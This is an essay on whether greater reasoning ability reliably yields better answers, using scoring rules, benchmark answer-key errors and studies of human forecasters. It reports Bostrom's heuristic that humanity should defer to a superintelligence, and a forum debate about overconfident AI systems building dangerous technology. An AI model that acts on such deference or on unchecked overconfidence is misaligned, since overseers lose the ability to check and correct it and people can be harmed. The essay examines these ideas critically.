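# Whether greater intelligence reliably improves answers to well-posed questions

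## What the claim says and what makes a question well posed

In its careful, narrow form, the claim is that when two reasoners have the same information and face the same fully specified question, the more capable one reliably gives the better answer. Whether more capable reasoners give better answers is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and an everyday problem in medicine, forecasting and the use of artificial intelligence.

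The reasoners may be people, groups, formulas or AI models. If one does better than another over a broad range of questions, it is "stronger" and the other is "weaker". The range has to be broad because if "stronger" meant better at the particular question being asked, the claim would be true by definition. Under the broad definition, a stronger reasoner can do better over ten thousand questions and still do worse on a particular hundred of them.

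The claim matters to someone who has answers from two reasoners and must decide how to use them, such as a patient with opinions from a specialist and a family doctor, or a firm with estimates from an AI model and an analyst. That person can use the stronger answer and drop the other. They can pool the two, combining them by a rule such as a weighted average. Or they can make one reasoner a checker, which judges whether the other's answer is right without having to produce one. Using another's judgement in place of one's own is deference. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, say that you defer to someone when you would rather make any decision with their opinions than with your own. Deference can also be limited to some subjects. In their example, people defer to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's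 bananas.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a well-known statement of what the claim implies in practice. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, summarises it in the entry *Principle of epistemic deference*: a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human one, has beliefs that are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. The entry calls this a heuristic, and whether to follow it is a separate question.

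### Making a question well posed

Two doctors can answer the question "Is this drug good?" differently without either making a mistake, because one is thinking of healthy fifty-year-olds and the other of frail patients who already take six medicines. Being more capable would not help either doctor give a better answer, because the question has no single correct answer.

Suppose the drug lowers blood pressure. Someone has to choose a population, an outcome, a period, a dose, a comparison and a standard for "good". The question could then be whether, among adults aged 50 to 75 with high blood pressure and no earlier stroke, taking 10 milligrams a day rather than a placebo prevents at least one stroke (fatal or not) per hundred patients in the five years after the first dose. This question has one answer, even if nobody knows it.

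The word "good" in the original question included a value judgement about side effects and cost, which the rewritten question excludes by stipulation. A capable reasoner might have chosen a more useful question, but the claim doesn't cover skill at choosing questions. The standard of correctness must also specify whether answers are judged against the true effect in the population or the result of a particular trial. A small trial can miss a real effect, so an answer can be right by one standard and wrong by the other.

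Some well-posed questions have a probability for an answer, such as "How likely is this patient, with this medical record, to have a stroke within five years?" The patient will either have a stroke or not, but from the record alone we can only estimate a probability. The question is well posed if the record supports one best estimate. Philosophers dispute whether evidence always supports one, and the claim doesn't cover questions where it doesn't.

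A question is well posed if its terms, conditions and standard of correctness are fixed, so that it has one answer, or one best probability given the information supplied.

### More capable or better informed

The philosopher Ned Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes two kinds of expert. A database-expert deserves trust because she has more information than you do, while an analyst-expert deserves it because she is better at judging what a piece of information implies. The claim concerns only analyst-experts. If a doctor who has seen a scan does better than one who hasn't, that isn't evidence for the claim, because the first doctor has more information.

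Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, draws the same distinction between judgement and information using two versions of a weather forecaster. In the first, she has plenty of meteorological data but is drunk, so her information is trustworthy but her judgement isn't. In the second, she is sober and puts the chance of rain at 5%. Her judgement is sound, but she doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. Elga's advice in the second case is to adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. This works only because judgement and information can be separated, which lets you combine her judgement with your additional information.

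"Same information" then means that both reasoners have the same evidence and differ only in what they infer from it. But a reasoner may not be able to use all the evidence it has. For example, the product of two very large primes determines what the primes are, but two people given that product may both be unable to find them in practice. Usable information is the part of the information in the data that a reasoner with limited computing power can extract. An ideal reasoner draws every consequence of its information and holds exactly the probabilities that the information supports. The claim has been proved for ideal reasoners, but no person or machine is one.

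Because of that gap, the weaker answer can still add independent information, meaning anything in it that bears on the truth and that the stronger answer does not already reflect. This is possible even when both reasoners read the same file, because the stronger one may have misread a line that the weaker one read correctly.

### Three readings of "reliably"

The main ambiguity in the claim is the word "reliably". On the strictest reading, the stronger reasoner gives the better answer every time. This is false if the stronger reasoner ever slips on an easy question that the weaker one gets right. On a second reading, the stronger reasoner has higher average accuracy, or a better average score, over some class of questions. On a third, the stronger reasoner is more likely to be right when the two give different answers. This last reading is the most relevant to someone who has to choose which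 answer to act on.

For yes/no questions the conditional reading is easy to calculate. Let the stronger reasoner be right 90% of the time and the weaker 70%, and let their errors be independent, so that a mistake by one tells you nothing about whether the other made one. Out of 100 questions, on average:

| | Weaker right | Weaker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger right | 63 | 27 |
| Stronger wrong | 7 | 3 |

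With only two possible answers, the reasoners disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. That happens on 27 + 7 = 34 of every 100 questions, and the stronger reasoner is right on 27 of those 34, or about 79%. It is therefore the better bet in a disagreement, but it is less likely to be right than its 90% record suggests.

Real errors are seldom independent, since reasoners trip over the same hard questions. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two accuracies and $d$ for the share of questions on which the answers differ. The questions that both get right cancel when you subtract one accuracy from the other, so the stronger reasoner's solo successes exceed the weaker's by exactly $a-b$, however their errors are related. Its share of the disagreements is therefore

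$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{a-b}{d}\right).$$

This is above one half whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. On yes/no questions, then, a higher average over a class guarantees the conditional reading over the same class, and the relation between the errors only changes the margin. If the weaker reasoner fails on every question where the stronger one fails, they disagree on 20 questions in 100 and the stronger is right on all 20. If they never fail together, they disagree on 40 and the stronger is right on 30, or 75%. Error correlation measures where a pair lies between these cases. It runs from −1 to 1, is 0 for independent errors, and is higher the more the errors go in the same direction on the same questions. (With accuracies of 90% and 70% it can only lie between about −0.22 and 0.51.)

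When questions have many possible answers, the stronger reasoner is right in a slightly smaller share of disagreements, because both reasoners can be wrong in different ways. If the two have the same accuracies and independence as before but never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on 37 questions in 100. The stronger is right on 73% of those, the weaker is right on 19%, and neither is right on the remaining 8%.

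All of this holds over a class of questions, but the person deciding has one question, which may be unusual for its class. Take 1,000 questions on which the stronger reasoner is again 90% accurate and the weaker 70%, and let 100 of them concern the town where the weaker reasoner lives. On those 100, the weaker reasoner scores 80% and the stronger 50%. The overall averages stay the same if the stronger reasoner gets about 94% of the other questions right and the weaker about 69%. If their errors are still independent, the stronger reasoner is right in only 20% of their disagreements about the town. The weaker reasoner probably has better information about its own town, which would put this case outside the claim, but practice on one type of problem could give a weaker reasoner the same advantage. The average and conditional readings mean little until someone specifies the class of questions.

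### Scoring probabilities

Answers like "70% likely" need a finer measure than right or wrong. The usual one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

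The squaring has a purpose. If the information supports a probability $p$ and a reasoner states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is uncertainty that nobody with that information can remove. The other term is the reasoner's error, which is zero only when $q=p$. Nobody can expect to gain by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.

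For probabilities, the average and conditional readings can differ. Suppose the information supports a probability of 0.7, and the stronger reasoner says 0.7 while the weaker says 0.9. In the 70% of cases where the event happens, the weaker forecast has the lower squared error, 0.01 against 0.09. When the event doesn't happen, the weaker forecast's error is 0.81 against 0.49. These losses are rarer but large enough to make its average error worse, 0.25 against 0.21. Anyone who counted which forecast landed nearer to the outcome would pick the wrong forecaster, and would grow more confident in that choice with each added case. A single outcome is even weaker evidence. Forecasts need scoring over many questions, by a rule that takes the stated probability into account.

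Even if an analyst has a good average record, you can improve on her forecasts by adjusting them down if you know they run high. A reasoner is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. An analyst may therefore be efficient relative to you but not relative to a colleague who knows her habits.

### When the answer key is wrong

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems developers use to score AI models, look like clear examples of well-posed questions. FrontierMath, run by the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. For each problem, a model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets either one point or none.

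In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After further review, the figure rose to 42%. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, dated 12 June, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. This is roughly what one would expect if models had been losing points for right answers. If every one of those errors had spoiled the scoring, a flawless mathematician would have lost about 40% of the points.

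Similar rankings also make sense, at least for errors that affect all models equally. Suppose the answer key to a yes/no test is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the reasoners' errors. A reasoner that is right 90% of the time then appears to score 82%, and one that is right 70% of the time appears to score 66%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the ranking stays the same.

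Faulty coding questions can do more damage. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each a real bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project. A model is given the report and the code and writes a change, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before it was included. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found material faults in 59.4% of them. This rate does not apply to the full set, because OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, but the roughly 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the set.

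In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One report was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the report doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. A report about `nthroot_mod`, which finds roots in modular arithmetic, describes one missing root, but the tests also cover two other problems that the original programmer fixed in the same change. In both cases the written question looks complete, but the tests check answers to a different question.

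A model can pass such a test if its training data included what the tests require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to the parameter's appearance in a later version of the software. In Hall's terms, the model had become a database-expert. Its score on that task is evidence of what its training data contained, so comparing it with a model that was not trained on the release notes breaks the condition of equal information. This kind of fault can change how models rank, whereas random errors in the answer key tend not to.

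OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. The faults included tests that are too strict, requests that leave out a requirement, requests that point towards the wrong behaviour, and tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline. Thin tests inflate a model's score by counting wrong answers as right, and a review of failures alone would miss them.

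An answer key can be wrong, just as a reasoner can. If the key to a yes/no test is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the test-taker's, then a test-taker who is right 70% of the time will be right in only 11% of the cases where they disagree with the key. For a test-taker who is right 98% of the time, the figure is 72%. When the two disagree and the test-taker is more accurate overall, the key is more likely to be wrong than the test-taker.

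## What having the same information guarantees

The claim has a short proof for the special case where the stronger reasoner is ideal. An ideal reasoner states exactly the probabilities that its information supports, so another reasoner with the same information cannot expect a better score.

### The proof

Let $X$ be everything the two reasoners have to work from, such as a patient's file and the medical knowledge they share. Let $Y$ be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the information supports is $p$, the average of $Y$ over all cases with that information. Let $q$ be any other answer that someone could work out from $X$, by any method. It misses the outcome by

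$$Y-q=(Y-p)+(p-q).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of the two brackets plus a cross term, $2(Y-p)(p-q)$. Among cases with the same information, $p-q$ is a constant and $Y-p$ averages to zero, because $p$ is the average of $Y$. The cross term therefore averages to zero too, which leaves

$$E[(Y-q)^2]=E[p(1-p)]+E[(q-p)^2],$$

where $E$ means the average over all cases. This is the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, averaged over everything that $X$ might be. Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is above zero unless $q$ equals $p$ (leaving aside cases that have no chance of occurring). So no expert, formula or computer working from $X$ can beat $p$ on average.

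The result doesn't depend on squaring. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that the ideal forecast has the best expected score under any strictly proper rule, both overall and for each possible state of the information. An ideal reasoner therefore has the best expected score for frail patients, for patients over 70, and for any other group that the shared information identifies.

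If the scoring rule isn't proper, the guarantee fails. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) simulates three forecasters who have the same information: HighInfoHannah, PessimisticPenny and OptimisticOmar. Only Hannah's forecasts are correctly specified. Two strictly proper rules rank her first, but an improper rule gives Penny the best average score.

### A positive test

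The psychologist Gigerenzer (2011) poses a problem about screening for breast cancer. Of the women screened, 1% have the disease. The test is positive for 90% of the women who have it and for 9% of those who don't. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have breast cancer?

Out of 10,000 women, 100 have the disease and 90 of those test positive. So do 891 of the other 9,900. Of the 981 positive results, 90 are correct, so the answer is 9.2%. Suppose a weaker reasoner answers 90% by confusing the chance of a positive result given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive result. This is a realistic mistake. An article from the Association for Psychological Science describes 1998 experiments by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which physicians' estimates for a similar problem ranged from 1% to 90%.

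The table gives Brier scores for both answers, and for a third reasoner who ignores the test and repeats the 1% prevalence.

| Answer after a positive test | If she is ill (9.2% of cases) | If she is well (90.8%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 0.825 | 0.008 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.737 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.090 |

The weaker reasoner's expected score is about nine times worse than the ideal reasoner's, but the weaker reasoner scores better on every woman who turns out to be ill. Nobody can exploit this, because the shared information doesn't show which women are ill. If it did, it would no longer support a probability of 9.2% for them.

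The answer of 1% scores almost as well as the ideal answer, so someone who would misread the test this badly is better off not seeing it. Holzmann and Eulert show that extra information never worsens an ideal reasoner's expected score, but they assume the reasoner uses it correctly.

### What the weaker answer tells an ideal reasoner

An ideal reasoner can't improve its answer by consulting the weaker one. Let $Z$ be the weaker reasoner's answer, worked out from $X$, perhaps with some random slips that have nothing to do with the truth. Then

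$$P(Y=1\mid X,Z)=P(Y=1\mid X).$$

Once you know $X$ and have drawn every consequence of it, hearing $Z$ leaves your probability where it was.

The data processing inequality is a more general statement of the same idea. In words, processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else. In symbols,

$$I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;X).$$

The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how much learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ on average. It equals $H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before learning $X$ and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

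Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, scores forecasts by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under log loss, the mutual information is the largest expected improvement that any method can get from $X$, compared with a forecast that ignores it. A method's expected loss is $H(Y\mid X)$ plus a penalty for departing from the supported probabilities, the same split as in the Brier score. By the data processing inequality, summarising $X$ or dropping parts of it cannot raise the maximum improvement.

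In the screening example, suppose the weaker reasoner says 90% after every positive test and 5% after every negative one. Both numbers are wrong, but a colleague who knows the reasoner's habits and hasn't seen the test result could infer it from them. On hearing "90%", the colleague could work out that the test was positive and the correct probability is 9.2%. If the weaker reasoner said 50% every time, the colleague would learn nothing. In either case, an ideal reasoner who has already seen the result gains nothing from the weaker reasoner's answer.

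These guarantees hold only if the weaker answer comes solely from the shared data. A nurse who has read the same file may also have noticed weight loss that the file doesn't record. By Holzmann and Eulert's result, the nurse's observation improves an ideal reasoner's expected score unless it is unrelated to the outcome once the file is taken into account. A stronger reasoner that isn't ideal may also gain from the weaker answer, for example if the stronger reasoner has misread the file.

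### Predicting a stronger reasoner's errors

A stronger reasoner that isn't ideal may still be epistemically efficient relative to you in some domain, which means that you can't improve on its answers there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed this concept, and Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains it.

You can't predict whether an efficient reasoner's answers will be too high or too low on average. When an ideal reasoner gives a patient a 9.2% chance of being ill, you can be 91% sure that the number will turn out too high, because most such patients are well. But it will be too high by 0.092 in those cases and too low by 0.908 in the rest, so the average error is zero. You can improve a reasoner's answers by shifting them only if you know that they are too high or too low on average. If events that it rates at 30% happen only 20% of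 the time, lowering those forecasts by 10 percentage points improves their expected Brier score by 0.01. In general, removing a known average bias of $b$ improves the expected score by $b^2$.

An efficient agent can still be wrong. In Arbital's example, a superintelligence may not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you shouldn't expect to be able to predict that it will overestimate by 10%. Any reasoning that led you to that prediction would also be available to the superintelligence, which could correct its estimate.

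The page compares this to share prices. Someone who claims to predict 10% monthly changes in the share prices of large American companies is almost certainly mistaken, even though prices in heavily traded markets can be badly wrong and sometimes correct sharply. Steady profits from selling options wouldn't be enough to show otherwise, since a rare large loss may eventually wipe them out.

The market analogy has a weakness. The page reports that a company's share price often rises just after it fires a chief executive who many traders had known for years was a bad choice. Traders could profit from a wrong share price by making trades that corrected it, but they couldn't profit from correcting the company's decision, so the mistake persisted. A single reasoner is more like the company than the market in this respect. Its biases disappear only if something in its training or its own checking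 finds and removes them.

A comment on the page gives a more formal argument, by contradiction. It assumes that an AI corrects any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors left in its own predictions. If people could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have removed it. So people can't predict any of them.

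The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mainly on the second premise, that the superintelligence is better at finding its own errors in every domain. A reasoner can be stronger overall without being better at this task. For example, a doctor may diagnose more accurately than her receptionist and still not realise that she underestimates how long appointments take.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection on the same page. He reads epistemic efficiency as roughly "smarter in every way", whereas people discussing advanced AI usually mean systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. He argues that becoming smarter in every way doesn't fundamentally change the safety problem or a system's economic value. He thinks this threshold is fundamental only to how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

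For someone deciding whether to keep a weaker reasoner involved, that exception matters most. If the stronger reasoner is efficient relative to the weaker one in the relevant domain, the weaker one can't improve its answers by correcting a bias. If the stronger reasoner is only better overall, it may still have biases to correct. In the page's reply to Christiano, efficiency is defended as very plausible for a system with enough cognitive power, but acknowledged to be often a stronger assumption than an argument needs.

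### Whether capable systems would correct themselves

A recent exchange on the forum LessWrong concerned whether a very capable system could still have predictable biases. Hua argues in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the first AI systems able to transform society might be overconfident and therefore build dangerous technology that they wrongly believe to be safe. One critic replied that a system capable of such damage would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and work out how to correct it.

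The critic mainly argued that general overconfidence is easy to detect, because it shows up in many kinds of task, and easy to fix, by lowering every stated confidence. Research also involves repeatedly deciding which approaches to pursue, so a system that was always overconfident would waste effort on approaches that fail and might never become dangerous.

Another participant defended Hua's concern by pointing out that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated, that is, not the best at giving probabilities that match how often things happen. The critic attributed this to selection effects and to people generally being bad at prediction. The defender agreed that a system could remove its biases on any particular class of questions. For example, it could compare its predictions with the results in past cases involving a symptom and a blood test, then correct for the differences.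 But it would have to do this for each class, and the defender expected the process to fail in some places. Results might be harder for the system to obtain than for people, or people might need fewer examples to notice a subgroup on which the system goes wrong. The system might also never have corrected its biases on a subject that suddenly became important.

The critic accepted that a dangerous system could plausibly be inefficient relative to humans in some domains, especially those with little data. Overconfidence across the board remained in dispute. Hua added that a system might be well calibrated on answers that are easy to verify and overconfident on the rest, and that developers often leave even easy problems unfixed.

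The concession matters because correcting a general bias can leave biases on particular types of question. Suppose a system assigns 90% confidence to its answers on two equally common types of question, and is right 90% of the time on the first and 70% on the second. Its overall accuracy is 80%. If it lowers every 90% to 80%, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but it is underconfident on the first type and overconfident on the second. A person who can tell the two types apart can still predict its errors. So the case for not adjusting a stronger reasoner's answers is better where it has had plenty of feedback on similar questions.

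### Better overall, worse on some questions

The proof only compares an ideal reasoner with everyone else, not two imperfect reasoners with each other. If two reasoners have the same information, the one whose answers have the smaller average squared distance from $p$ has the better expected Brier score, but its answers may not be closer to $p$ on every type of question.

Suppose two reasoners use the same 1,000 patient files to estimate the risk of a complication. In 900 files the patient has a common condition, and in the other 100 the patient has a rare one.

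| | Common condition (900) | Rare condition (100) | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability supported by the file | 30% | 20% | |
| Stronger reasoner's answer | 40% | 50% | |
| Weaker reasoner's answer | 50% | 30% | |
| Stronger reasoner's expected score | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.223 |
| Weaker reasoner's expected score | 0.250 | 0.170 | 0.242 |

The stronger reasoner scores better overall but clearly worse on the rare condition, although neither reasoner has any private information. Anyone who knew this could use the stronger reasoner's answer for the common condition and the weaker one's for the rare condition. Their expected score would be 0.215, which is better than either reasoner's alone, while an ideal reasoner would score 0.205. Researchers have found such exceptions among AI models, but how often real reasoners differ in this way has to be measured.

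Two valid scoring rules can even rank the same pair of forecasters differently overall when a forecast comes from a flawed model or contains estimation error, according to a result by Patton cited in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026). In the screening example, the information supports an answer of 9.2% after a positive test. If one reasoner says 1% and another says 20%, the 1% answer has the better (lower) expected Brier score (0.090 against 0.095), but the 20% answer has the better expected log loss (0.35 against 0.43), because log loss heavily penalises giving a low probability to something that happens. An answer of 9.2% scores better than both under either rule.

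If missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary second test, a scoring rule that penalises the 1% answer more may be the right choice. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) advises choosing a rule to suit the application, because the rule determines which of two imperfect forecasts scores better. Which of two real reasoners is stronger can therefore depend on how their answers will be used.

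### When the shared information is wrong

The proof also assumes that the shared information is true. Suppose both reasoners believe the prevalence is 1%, but the woman has come to a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. After a positive test, her actual probability of having the disease is 71%. A careful reasoner using the stated prevalence still says 9.2%, and one that makes a small arithmetic error might say 12%. Both answers are far too low, and their near agreement is not evidence that the prevalence is right, because both reasoners took it from the same source.

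A bad reasoner may even do better here. Among women at this clinic with a positive result, the 9.2% answer has a worse expected Brier score (0.592) than the 90% answer (0.239). The reasoner who said 90% neglected the prevalence, which happens to help when the stated figure is much too low. Its answer beats 9.2% whenever the true prevalence is above about 9%. This is luck, because neglecting the prevalence does great harm when the stated figure is correct. But when a weaker reasoner does better in a few cases, the cause could be a fault in the shared information or a mistake by the stronger reasoner.

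A more capable reasoner might notice that 1% is an odd figure for a specialist clinic, but only if something else in its information conflicts with the figure. If the file doesn't mention the clinic, reasoning about the file can't reveal the problem.

### When there is nothing more to predict

Greater ability does not improve answers to some questions, because the information is of little or no use for predicting the outcome. For example, nobody can predict a fair coin toss with better than 50% accuracy.

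Greater ability may also help very little when an outcome is only slightly predictable. Suppose a machine tosses 100 fair coins and shows you the results. It then prints "yes" with a probability equal to the share of heads, so 53 heads give a 53% chance. A reasoner who always counts the heads correctly and forecasts that share has an expected Brier score of 0.2475. Someone who ignores the coins and always says 50% scores 0.25. The perfect counter's score is 1% better, and no reasoner working from the coins can improve on it.

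The same data may support good predictions about one date and almost none about another. Catt gives the example of an artificial monthly series in which each value depends partly on the previous month and partly on the same month a year earlier. He measures information in nats; learning the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.69 nats. This month's value carries 0.14 nats about next month, about 0.0004 about the month six months ahead, and about half a nat about the same month next year. If a forecaster has only this month's value, skill can therefore help a great deal in predicting twelve months ahead but hardly at all in predicting six. Catt notes that when the available information is close to zero, no method can do materially better than ignoring it, whatever the scoring rule.

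Predictable and unpredictable questions can also look alike. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, considers a sequence in which every second digit comes from π and the rest are random. He describes a universal predictor that gives more weight to continuations with short descriptions. As the sequence grows, the probability it assigns to the correct next digit of π approaches 1, while the probability it assigns to each possible random digit approaches 0.1. No computer can run this predictor exactly, but a person who recognises π can do the same on this sequence. That person would get 55% of the digits right on average, compared with 10% for someone who sees only noise. A test made up only of the random digits would make the two look equally able, because both would get 10% on average.

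## Checking the record of people and simple formulas

No proof shows which of two imperfect reasoners will do better on a given kind of question, so someone choosing between their answers has to look at their track records. People who do well on tests of general ability usually answer other well-posed questions more accurately too, but their advantage is much larger on logic puzzles than on forecasts, and in one well-known experiment it shrank when politics was involved. Many studies have also found simple formulas to be more accurate than trained professionals.

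### Logic puzzles and base rates

Logic puzzles nearly meet the claim's conditions, because everyone reads the same few lines and the right answer is fixed. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, gave 64 of them to each of 112 students at the University of Saskatchewan. In one, the premises are that all cannons are pooblings and that no pooblings are weapons. The conclusion, that some cannons are weapons, is believable but doesn't follow. For half of the problems, the students had to judge whether the conclusion followed, and for the other half, whether it was true in the real world.

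The researchers measured ability by averaging scores on an IQ test, a numeracy test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. They split the students into four groups by ability. Group membership accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy between students, which is a large effect in psychology.

A second experiment, with 224 students, used probabilities. A student might read that a study included 997 people from one group and three from another, and that Jack, picked at random from the 1,000, fitted the stereotype of the smaller group. The student then estimated the chance that Jack belonged to one of the groups, using either the statistics or the stereotype, as instructed. Here ability accounted for 13% of the variation. Half the students had about five seconds to answer once the whole problem was on the screen. The deadline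 lowered the average score from 75 to 71, but the researchers found no sign that it changed the abler students' advantage. So the advantage doesn't come only from thinking longer. *The smart intuitor* (Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, 2020) likewise links cognitive capacity to better intuitions rather than to more deliberation.

The advantage depended on which question the students had to answer. When logic and belief led to different answers, the least able group was better at judging belief than logic, while the more able groups were better at judging logic. On these problems, scores for judging logic rose steeply with ability, but scores for judging belief stayed fairly flat.

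These experiments probably overstate how much general ability matters. Two of the four ability tests consist of reasoning problems much like the ones in the experiment, so part of the relationship comes from that overlap. The students also knew whether to use the statistics or the stereotype. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008) mostly left participants to notice for themselves what a problem required, and found that many common biases, including neglect of base rates, were unrelated to cognitive ability. Greater ability may help people apply a rule without helping them notice that it applies.

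### Forecasting world events

Forecasts are a harder test because nobody knows the answer when the question is asked. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 volunteers in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The researchers' team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the other university teams. Over two years, the volunteers could give probabilities on 199 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012.

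The study's version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so on a yes/no question it is twice the simple squared difference. The volunteers averaged 0.30, while giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.53. The table shows how several measures correlated with a forecaster's score, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions each person chose. Lower scores are better, so a negative correlation means that higher values of the measure went with greater accuracy.

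| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning (Raven's matrices) | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 |

A correlation of 0.23 is a weak basis for choosing between two forecasters. If reasoning scores and accuracy both follow a bell curve, then in a random pair, the forecaster with the higher reasoning score will be more accurate about 57% of the time.

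The relationship would probably be stronger in the general population. Every volunteer had a degree, and they averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the reasoning test, compared with 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. A narrow range of ability weakens any correlation with ability. But someone choosing between two specialists or two analysts is also choosing within a narrow range, so the weak correlation may be the relevant one.

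The high figure for updating also needs careful interpretation. A forecaster who returns to a question a week later has another week of news, which is an advantage in information rather than reasoning. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared, while the effect of intelligence remained.

Even that effect seemed to weaken with practice. The correlation between reasoning scores and accuracy was −0.22 over the first 50 questions and −0.10 over the last 50. A forecaster's record was more informative. The researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when the average person had attempted only 15. Over the remaining questions, the two groups' scores stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on average.

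### Forecasting one's own survival

In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), Chris Dawson of the University of Bath studied 3,946 people over 50 in England, a sample with a much wider range of ability. They had stated their chances of living to a given age, such as 75, and Dawson compared their answers with official life tables. After adjustments for health and habits, the average error was about 18 percentage points. People with higher IQs made smaller errors, whether they were too optimistic or too pessimistic. According to the university's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, the lowest-scoring 2.5% made errors more than twice as large as those of the highest-scoring 2.5%.

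IQ tends to go with wealth, education and health, any of which might improve a forecast. Dawson therefore also used genetic variants linked to IQ. Events later in life can't change a person's genes, so this method rules out explanations such as illness lowering both IQ scores and forecast accuracy. An IQ one standard deviation higher was associated with errors roughly 10% smaller when he used test scores, and nearly 20% smaller when he used the genetic variants. The second estimate assumes that the variants affect forecasts only through IQ, which is hard to establish because some may also affect education or health.

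A life table is also an imperfect standard for judging one person's prediction. A woman just diagnosed with a serious illness may be right to put her chances below the table's figure, but the study would count part of the difference as error unless its adjustments captured her illness. In *Who Can Predict Their Own Demise?*, Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues (2017) instead compared Americans' stated chances of reaching 75 with whether they did. The predictions were poor and, on average, too pessimistic. Men's were less accurate than women's, but the researchers attribute this to men's higher death rate, which makes their survival to 75 more uncertain. In Brier score terms, men's predictions had more of the error that nobody with the same information could remove.

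### When the right answer is unwelcome

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) provide the main counter-evidence on human ability in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results, which in one version concerned a skin cream, and asked what it showed.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

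Many people compare 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and conclude that the cream works. But 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the users were more likely to get worse. Another version swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer. Two more used the same numbers for cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and asked about crime falling or rising instead of a rash getting better or worse.

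Across all four versions, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. As usual, the most numerate tenth did far better than the rest on the skin cream versions, where 75% of them were right, but only 57% of them were right on the gun ban versions.

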